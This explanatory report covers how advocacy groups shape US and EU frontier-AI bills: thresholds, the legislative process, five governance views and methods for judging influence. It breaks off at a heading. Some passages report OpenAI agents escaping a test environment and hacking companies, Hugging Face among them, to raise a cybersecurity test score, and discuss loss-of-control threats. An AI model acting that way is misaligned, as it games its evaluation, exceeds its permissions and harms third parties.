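# How advocacy groups shape AI legislation

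## Background: the bills, the groups and the basic terms

Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, several American states and the US Congress have written laws for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The American bills deal mostly with catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The states have moved first. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

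Organisations outside government have helped shape nearly all of these bills, and they fall roughly into four categories. Safety groups include Encode Justice (now Encode) and the Secure AI Project. Industry associations and investors include the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-source developers publish software and models for others to build on. Civil-rights and labour groups include the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. These categories are loose. For example, Anthropic, which builds frontier models, supported California's SB 53 alongside unions and safety groups, while several business associations opposed it.

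### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and can take on many different tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Since "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators usually use a number instead. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and engineers abbreviate the usual kind as FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer.

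As a rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

Such a compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate its model's training compute before training starts. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year from 2027 on whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. But compute is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, he objected that it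 singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Most of the bills also set a financial threshold, to spare smaller firms. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026. Every developer above the threshold of 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report for each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and submit to a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue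 and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed outside body to continually assess their safeguards.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a fairly settled meaning in these texts. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition excludes discrimination by a hiring system and most of the other everyday harms that civil-rights groups work on.

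### Closed models, open weights and open source

The parameters that training adjusts are also called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. It can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download it, run it privately and train it further, which produces a derivative model. The original developer can't recall the copies, and a user with some skill can remove the model's built-in refusals.

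Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. Under the long-standing software definition, an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, extended it to AI in 2024. Besides the weights, a developer must release the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many models that companies advertise as open source do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required firms with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. The distinction matters in legislation because the definition of "open-source" can determine whether an exemption covers most open-weight models. SB 53 covers both forms of release because its term "deploy" includes making a model available to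 others for use, modification or copying.

### The main laws and bills

| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since 1 August 2024; duties apply in stages | Regulates AI uses by level of risk, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| SB 1047 | California | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Would have required safety protocols, outside audits and reasonable care against critical harms |
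| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | Requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical incidents |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed 19 December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Follows SB 53 closely, with faster incident reports and a dedicated state office |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed July 2026 | A frontier-safety law closely related to the California and New York ones |
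| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026; pending in the House | Would create national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and limit state ones |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that SB 53 instead works through policies and reporting and imposes no such downstream liability. Between the two bills, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 is intended to carry out their recommendations.

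New York's law was also stronger at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it to more closely match California's law. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California allows 15 days.

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, is the least settled entry in the table. On 19 November 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of a rewritten version that would preserve stricter state laws, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay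 Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers.

### How a bill becomes law, and where outsiders can act

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author. An outside organisation, called the bill's sponsor, may supply the idea and often the first draft. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Elsewhere, "sponsor" usually means a legislator. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, lists members of Congress as sponsors. Drafting is the earliest stage at which an outside group can act, and probably the most valuable, because everyone else then argues over the sponsor's text.

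The bill next goes to a policy committee. Organisations send letters stating their position before the public hearing, where their representatives may testify. Committee staff write an analysis for members that names supporters and opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), recorded outright opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended", in effect offering to drop their opposition if certain clauses were changed.

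A bill that costs the state money must also pass an appropriations committee, where members can amend it or quietly let it die. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes.

Amendments can come very late. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025, but its last major amendments were made on 5 September. The committee took it up again on 11 September, the Assembly passed it the next day, and the Senate accepted the new text 29 to 8 on 13 September. The committee listed more than a dozen changes since its earlier vote, including the removal of mandatory independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" but did not say which opponent had asked for which change. It also warned that some groups might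 not have had time to update their positions, so an official list of supporters and opponents may reflect their views on an earlier version of the bill.

The governor may sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but California's legislature has not done so for more than four decades. In practice, the governor's decision is therefore the last chance for advocates to influence the outcome, and they send letters asking for a signature or a veto. Advocates also do this in other states. CCIA testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it. New York's governor has more room to bargain because she can make her signature conditional on later amendments, as Hochul did.

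Congress follows a similar process, but a bill can stop at more points. Members sometimes circulate a discussion draft to collect criticism before introducing a bill. The FRONTIER Act grew out of one, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it by subject. H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee.

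Outside groups took part while the bill was still a draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan gave similar credit to Public Knowledge, a technology-policy nonprofit that had criticised the draft and later backed the bill. These press releases are good evidence that the groups had access but weaker evidence of what they changed, because the legislators who issued them want to show broad support.

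After a bill is introduced, a committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never get that far. Those that do still need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. In the EU, lobbyists approach three institutions. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend it and then negotiate a common text. The EU has no equivalent of the president's veto.

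### What advocacy organisations may do, and what they must disclose

Effective altruism (EA), a movement with roots in Oxford around 2010, tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its followers give to causes such as malaria prevention and animal welfare, and part of the movement funds work on catastrophic risk from AI, including policy groups. A group is properly called "EA-linked" when it has a documented tie to the movement through funding, staff or declared aims, not merely because it agrees with effective altruists about a bill.

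US tax law shapes what these groups can do. A charity, called a 501(c)(3) after the relevant section of the tax code, can offer its donors a tax deduction. It may lobby for or against bills within limits, but it may not support or oppose candidates. It must publish an annual return showing its income, spending and senior salaries, but it usually doesn't have to name its donors. Private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, face much tighter limits on lobbying. They must also list the grants they make, so researchers can often use those lists to find out who funds a group.

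An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction. It files a public return similar to a charity's and can generally keep donors' names private. Many organisations run both a charity and an advocacy nonprofit, the first for research and the second for lobbying. Trade associations fall under a separate category, 501(c)(6). They are broadly as free to lobby, and the members who fund them have similar privacy.

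Groups that employ lobbyists must register and file quarterly spending reports, with Congress for federal lobbying and with the Secretary of State for lobbying in California. The reports list the bills or issues and the amounts spent, but groups don't have to disclose which words their lobbyists asked legislators to add or remove.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies and unions, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its spending and its donors above $200 to the Federal Election Commission. But if the donor is an advocacy nonprofit, the filing may name only the nonprofit and not the people who gave it the money.

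## The competing views of how AI should be governed

Tax returns and lobbying reports help show who pays for a campaign, but they reveal less about what the campaigners want from a law. That depends on which harms they fear most and when they think the state should step in. Most positions in the debate come from five views, and many organisations hold more than one.

### Duties on developers before harm occurs

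In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned that the next generation of models could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, perhaps "within years, rather than decades". The professors did not trust companies to prevent this voluntarily, given their "massive incentives to do otherwise". They thought precautions could work, since industry and governments had already made aircraft and medicines much safer. They therefore wanted the law to require the largest developers to test their models and guard against catastrophe before anything goes wrong.

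The professors called SB 1047 "the bare minimum". The bill set up no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them liable for a catastrophe that was not their fault. Employees of leading AI companies backed the bill a month later, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) that testing for severe harms was "feasible and appropriate".

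Feasibility is the most doubtful part of the argument. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, objected that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy". An industry lobbyist told Lovely that airlines, by comparison, have established best practices. If Lofgren is right, a developer could pass every required test and still release a dangerous model, or spend heavily on precautions that protect nobody.

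The professors also answered a related charge, that the risks were science fiction. If so, they wrote, companies should have no issue with being accountable for them. This reply is weak because tests cost money even when there is nothing to find, and it does not address Lofgren's point about method. Anthropic offered a better reply while legislators were still amending the bill. It proposed that developers write their own safety plans and share liability for a catastrophe if a plan that fell short of best practice had contributed to it. Standards could then rise as the science improved. But this "deterrence model", as Anthropic called it, would have given up most enforcement before harm occurred, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, was reluctant to go that far.

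Lofgren also thought that the bill leaned towards hypothetical dangers. That view has been harder to maintain since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked at least two companies, including the open-model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The break-ins fell far short of what SB 53 defines as a catastrophe, but the agents had acted outside their developer's control.

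### Punishing misuse and leaving development free

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the government to intervene only after someone has used AI to cause harm. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that governments have usually regulated technologies by how people use them. Hurting someone with a hammer is a crime, but legislators don't write a separate law on how to make hammers. Existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to offenders who use AI. He added that rules on development hurt start-ups most, because they can't afford the lawyers and engineers that large companies assign to compliance. He concluded that legislators should punish harmful uses, give prosecutors the training to bring cases and leave model development alone.

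Perault described rules on AI development as "a tax on math" in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reported an earlier, similar complaint from the entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who argued that SB 1047 regulated "AI technology instead of AI applications".

This position is often called light-touch regulation, but supporters of SB 1047 also used the phrase for their bill. Bengio (2024), replying to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, called it a "light touch and measured first step". The two sides disagree less about how heavy the rules should be than about whether they should apply to developers before any harm occurs or to offenders afterwards.

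The hammer analogy works poorly for catastrophes. Punishment protects people when it deters the offender or when a court can compensate victims, and neither is likely with someone willing to start an epidemic. The historical premise is also incomplete, since governments do regulate how companies make aircraft and medicines. The Hugging Face break-in raises a further difficulty, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its own system and involved no criminal misusing the model.

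a16z has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a federal office to test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evade human control. Developers of the more powerful base models would also publish a few basic facts, such as intended uses and licence terms. The tests could alert the government to a danger before anyone died from it, but the roadmap does not specify what officials should do when a test finds one.

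The premise about start-ups is also open to question. Few start-ups would have met SB 1047's cost threshold, and Lovely pointed out that a16z had invested in OpenAI and Facebook. Those investments are a reason to check how many small companies a bill would cover, though they don't refute the firm's argument.

### Openness as a check on concentrated power

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has led much of the public argument for open models. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people can abuse such models, but said the same of proprietary ones. In the signatories' experience, "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer". They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

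Their other premise is that large companies have too much power over AI. Mozilla told the White House that "a handful of dominant tech companies" were in a position to control the major AI systems. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) treated control of the infrastructure behind AI as more important than the latest capabilities. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a House committee that openness helps civil society, universities and policymakers "counterbalance the power of big private companies".

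On these premises, the law should protect the publication of weights and restrict it only for the marginal risk that a model adds. Mozilla and its allies asked the Commerce Department to use this test in 2024. This position overlaps with that of a16z, which also appeals to competition, but it does not justify leaving the largest closed developers unregulated. Mozilla asked the White House to prioritize accountability as well as openness.

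The claim that outside scrutiny makes openly released models safer comes from open-source software, and it applies poorly to AI models. Maintainers of an open-source program can publish a fix for a flaw that outsiders find, and users will want to install it. But if outsiders find that a published model gives dangerous help, a user who wants that help can keep the old copy and has no reason to switch to a safer version.

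Scrutiny does more good when someone can still remove the product. In July 2026 the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Delangue about apps on his company's site, Hugging Face, that produce fake nude images. The committee cited a finding by the watchdog AI Forensics that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing apps would undress a clothed woman in a photograph when given a six-word instruction. Hugging Face can act on the finding because the apps run on its servers.

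Advocates of openness reply that closed models also fail, sometimes where outsiders can't see. Microsoft and other companies made this argument in a July 2026 open letter, which *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since the agents belonged to a company that keeps its leading models closed. But a failure by a closed developer does not show that publishing the same model would have been as safe. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

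### Priority for present harms

Some campaigners think the debate over frontier models is about the wrong harms. Alex Hanna is head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit created by former Google AI ethics researchers. She told CalMatters in 2024 that SB 1047 focused too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She would rather legislators considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination. She argues that AI systems are harming identifiable people now and that legislators, whose attention is limited, should start with the harms they can already document.

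Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, goes further and suspects that talk of extinction crowds out meaningful present-day regulation. Her view is close to the charge of regulatory capture. The fight over SB 1047 counts against the strongest version of this charge, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a bill about catastrophic risk. If the companies had promoted fear of extinction to avoid regulation, that fear also made it easier for Wiener to propose the bill.

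The dispute matters in practice because a law written for one kind of harm may do nothing about the other. A landlord can reject tenants unfairly with a small, cheap model that no compute threshold will cover. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, but discrimination often depends on how an employer or insurer uses the finished system, so campaigners want the legal duties to fall on those who use it.

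The weakest premise is that work on catastrophic risk takes attention away from present harms. California's legislature considered bills on both in 2024. Assembly Bill 2930, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required impact assessments and made discriminatory AI illegal in fields such as housing, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against it, as had nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer, Genentech and the dating company Bumble. A bill on discrimination affects every company that uses AI to make decisions about people, so it can attract more opponents than a bill aimed at a few developers. This broad opposition explains the bill's failure better than competition from SB 1047 does. The same legislature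 also passed bills against AI-generated child pornography and election deepfakes.

Hanna would reply that SB 1047 still "got the most noise", and that publicity matters when industry is working to weaken a less famous bill. The record of one session can't settle this. Not everyone on her side saw a conflict, however. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the discrimination bill, complained of "gaping holes" in California's rules but called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047, has called the choice between short-term and long-term risks a false one.

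### Slowing or banning the most advanced systems

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer a slower race. The world also lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

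Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces the text and gives a rough early count by company, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, which gives it more weight than those percentages suggest but does not show what most of their staff think.

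Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go much further. Their bill, introduced on 23 September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the prohibitions could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

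The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence argue from the risk of losing control of AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists the summer's break-ins and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their safeguards fell behind. The sponsors claim that none of the companies took meaningful steps to keep those promises. That claim is too strong, because Sam Altman had said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But he chose when to pause and when to resume, and the sponsors want to take that choice away from companies.

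The phrase "a broad range" in the definition of superintelligence will cause problems. Current models already match people on many tasks, so a prosecutor and a developer could interpret the phrase very differently.

The more basic objection is that a ban at home would let China take the lead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences. His bill would also make international agreements and export controls part of US policy. In an earlier press release, his office noted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said they would favour slowing down if others did. The comparison with Reagan is incomplete because the 1987 missile treaty relied on inspections, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier"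 say that the equivalent tools for AI don't yet exist. Without them, a government could still stop its own developers, but it could not be sure that a rival had done the same.

### The five views applied to one model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model, and outside testers say it may help a novice make a pathogen. The model gave useful answers, but nobody knows whether a novice could follow them in a laboratory. Much of the disagreement over how to govern AI is about whether the company should have to show that such a model is safe before releasing it, or the government should have to show that it is dangerous before restricting it.

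Advocates of catastrophic-risk regulation would make the developer responsible for investigating evidence that a model is dangerous, trying to reduce the danger, and withholding the weights if it can't, because publication is irreversible. The legislation they have supported varies in strictness. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care might have blocked such a release, whereas SB 53 would block it only if a large developer's own framework did. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would require the developer to take part in a government testing programme. Its definition of "deploy", reproduced on Congress.wiki, includes releasing an open-source system, so the developer could not publish the weights without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* put the minimum penalty at $1 million a day.

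Under a16z's approach, the company could publish the model. Prosecutors would charge anyone who used it to make a weapon, and victims could sue the developer for negligence, though a judge should take account of any safeguards the developer had adopted in good faith. The roadmap's federal testing office could also study the model. Without evidence that the model added to the danger from existing tools, a16z would see no case for a new restriction.

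Advocates of openness would also ask how much the model helps a novice beyond what textbooks, search engines and older open models already offer. If it adds little, they would say the law should let the company publish it, but by the same standard a large increase would support a restriction. They would therefore want independent researchers to check the test result, which is difficult because a full account of the test might help someone make the pathogen.

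Campaigners on present harms have no distinct position on pathogens, and the discrimination bill they supported in 2024 would not have stopped the release. They could accept a rule against such a release, but they would object if legislators did nothing more, since people could use the same weights to screen tenants or make sexual images of children. They would want duties on the businesses that use the model, whatever the testers found.

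Sanders and Casar would not let the company publish the model. Their bill would require federal approval before advanced models are deployed, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" took no position on a case like this, and some of them might well publish the model.

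### Alliances across party and industry lines

None of the five views belongs to one party. Conservatives have defended state AI laws against federal efforts to override them. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's most prestigious VC pitches AI regulatory ideas to Congress* described a letter defending those laws, written by Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, and signed by nearly 300 state lawmakers. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his planned consumer protections, "We have a right to do this."

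Some Republicans also accept the case for catastrophic-risk rules. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office combines child-safety duties for chatbot companies with a federal programme to study loss of control. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office begins with the governance of frontier models. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the two already shared an opposition to data centres. Trump told the United Nations that month, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

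Opposition to regulation also crosses party lines. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* shows free-market groups such as R Street and TechFreedom signing with the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology association. Some politicians have changed sides. Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. By November 2026 he was a co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

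Companies and their staff can also disagree. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while its former head of alignment research, Jan Leike, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI signed the employees' statement supporting the bill.

Groups with different premises can back the same bill because they only have to agree on the duties it imposes. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' own list of supporters, which included the service workers' union SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists. Few of these organisations exist to prevent AI catastrophes, but a union has its own reasons to support whistleblower protections, which SB 1047 included. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, saw it as a question of who sets safety standards, a concern that doesn't depend on any forecast about pathogens.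 The campaign group PauseAI endorsed the bill even though it wants to halt frontier development, which the bill would have let continue.

People with opposite instincts about regulation have also agreed on a method. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed *The merits of SB 813*, a letter supporting another California bill, together with Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. They praised the bill for being able to adapt as the technology changed, which appeals both to those who expect the dangers to grow and to those who fear that today's rules will soon be obsolete.

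Vague wording can hold a coalition together too. Mowshowitz admired the drafting of "Pacing the Frontier" because people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, disliked it for the same reason. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant the end of human control.

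## What it means to influence a bill, and how it can be shown

An advocacy group influences a bill only if the outcome differs from what would have happened without the group. The law may have different provisions or, if the group opposed the bill, no law may pass. When a bill backed by a broad coalition passes, every member can claim credit, but some of those claims can be wrong, because legislators may have had other reasons to pass it.

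Nobody can observe what would have happened to a bill without an advocacy group's involvement, so every claim of influence is partly a guess. Campaigners and journalists often rely on evidence that is easier to see, such as meetings or a group's satisfaction with the final text, but both can mislead.

### Access, agreement and capture

Access is the chance to put a case to the people who decide. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman attended a televised White House meeting with President Trump on 10 December 2025, a day before Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Few lobbyists get closer than that, but officials had probably drafted most of the order by then. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that the administration had renewed its call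 for a ban on state rules the month before.

Agreement with a law is also weak evidence of influence. Anthropic supported SB 53, but three nonprofits sponsored it, so we can infer little from Anthropic's support about how much it shaped the text. Conversely, a group can influence a law it dislikes. Several business associations opposed SB 53, and legislators removed its mandatory audits before passing it.

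Regulatory capture requires influence, but also a judgement about the public interest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A company that persuades legislators to fix a badly worded clause has influenced the law without capturing it. A harmful law that no company wanted isn't capture either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". Officials who know less about a technology than the companies they regulate will naturally ask those companies for advice, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers this danger especially serious in AI.

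The term "regulatory capture" has two meanings. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms seek strict rules because they keep out new competitors. Later scholars extended the term to firms that obtain weak rules or none. People debating AI use both meanings, often without saying which.

### Four routes to influence

A group can set the agenda, which means deciding which problems legislators take up and which solutions they consider. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Two years later, SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If legislators copied the practice, Anthropic influenced the law without having to ask them for the requirement.

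Groups also supply text, either a whole draft or an amendment. This is the easiest route to trace, because researchers can compare a group's letters with successive versions of the bill. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) does this for a California bill on disclosing training data. Early amendments reduced the duty from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". In the Senate, opponents complained that the bill didn't distinguish between levels of risk and defined AI systems too broadly. Senators then limited the bill to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and applied the duty only to a system's original developer. The opponents got a narrower law, though not one confined to high-risk systems.

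Evidence works less directly. A group may offer test results, legal analysis or examples of harm, hoping to change what officials believe, but officials can acknowledge the evidence without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

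Blocking means stopping a bill or one of its clauses. Opponents can persuade a committee to hold the bill, ask the governor for a veto, or threaten to spend money against its supporters at the next election. A veto like that of SB 1047 is visible, but if a threat deters a legislator from introducing a bill, there is no text to compare and perhaps no record of the threat. Researchers therefore probably undercount blocking more than the other routes.

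### Preference attainment and its limits

Political scientists often begin with preference attainment, the share of a group's stated demands that the final law meets. If a group makes 10 demands and the law meets 6, its raw score is 60 per cent. But if the first draft already met 4 of those 6, lobbying after the bill's introduction can have secured at most 2 of the 6 demands still unmet, or a third.

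Even those 2 gains may not be due to the group, because another group may have asked for the same changes or the bill's author may have planned them anyway. But the group may deserve credit for the first 4 if it helped write the draft or persuaded legislators to keep those clauses when opponents attacked them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence beyond the score.

The score also treats a small change to a reporting deadline as equal to a new rule on liability. A group can raise its score by asking only for what it expects to get, while one that makes ambitious demands as a bargaining tactic will look less successful than it was. A better method is to take a dated list of demands, judge how much each one matters, and follow each through every draft. The researcher then looks for a record that connects the demand to the change. Such records are often vague, as the committee analysis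 of SB 53 was.

### What lobbying disclosures count

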